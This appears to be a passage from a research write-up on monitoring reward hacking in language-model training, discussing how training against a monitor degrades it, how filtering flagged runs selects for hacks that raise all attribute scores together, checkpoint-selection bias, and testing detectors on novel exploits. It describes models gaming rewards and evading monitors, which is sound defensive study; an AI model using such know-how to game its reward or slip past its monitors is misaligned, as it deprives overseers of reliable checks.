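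Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, obtained a more encouraging result for monitors used only to adjust the reward. By step 720, these monitors still flagged nearly all of the hacking responses supplied as a test, while a monitor put directly into the training loss raised no alarms. The training loss gives the policy exact information about how to lower the monitor's score, whereas a reward only shows which answers scored better. Miao and colleagues use their outlier distance both as a detector and as a training penalty, and a developer who does both should not expect the detector to stay as reliable as before.

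Using the alarm only to choose among checkpoints or runs is less risky than training against it, because the policy gets no reward for keeping the signal low. But the choice still favors hacks that the alarm misses. In the earlier example, discarding all 24 runs with alarms leaves 76, including 4 that are hacking and that the same alarm can't identify. If the developers repeatedly copy the settings of surviving runs into their next project, they will gradually select for hacks that raise all the attribute scores together.

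Random noise adds to the problem. If ten checkpoints have the same true spread and the engineer picks the one with the lowest measured spread, that measurement will be too low by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Remeasuring the spread on fresh prompts corrects this error, but the final choice also needs an evaluation that was not used to select the checkpoint, to catch hacks that the attribute scores cannot detect.

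The same difficulty affects collections of test runs. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that a fixed set of known hacks encourages people to tune detectors to those hacks. They recommend training models to produce new exploits and testing the detectors on those. For an attribute alarm, the new exploits should include some that raise all the scores evenly, since a collection containing only exploits that make the scores diverge would overstate the alarm's recall.
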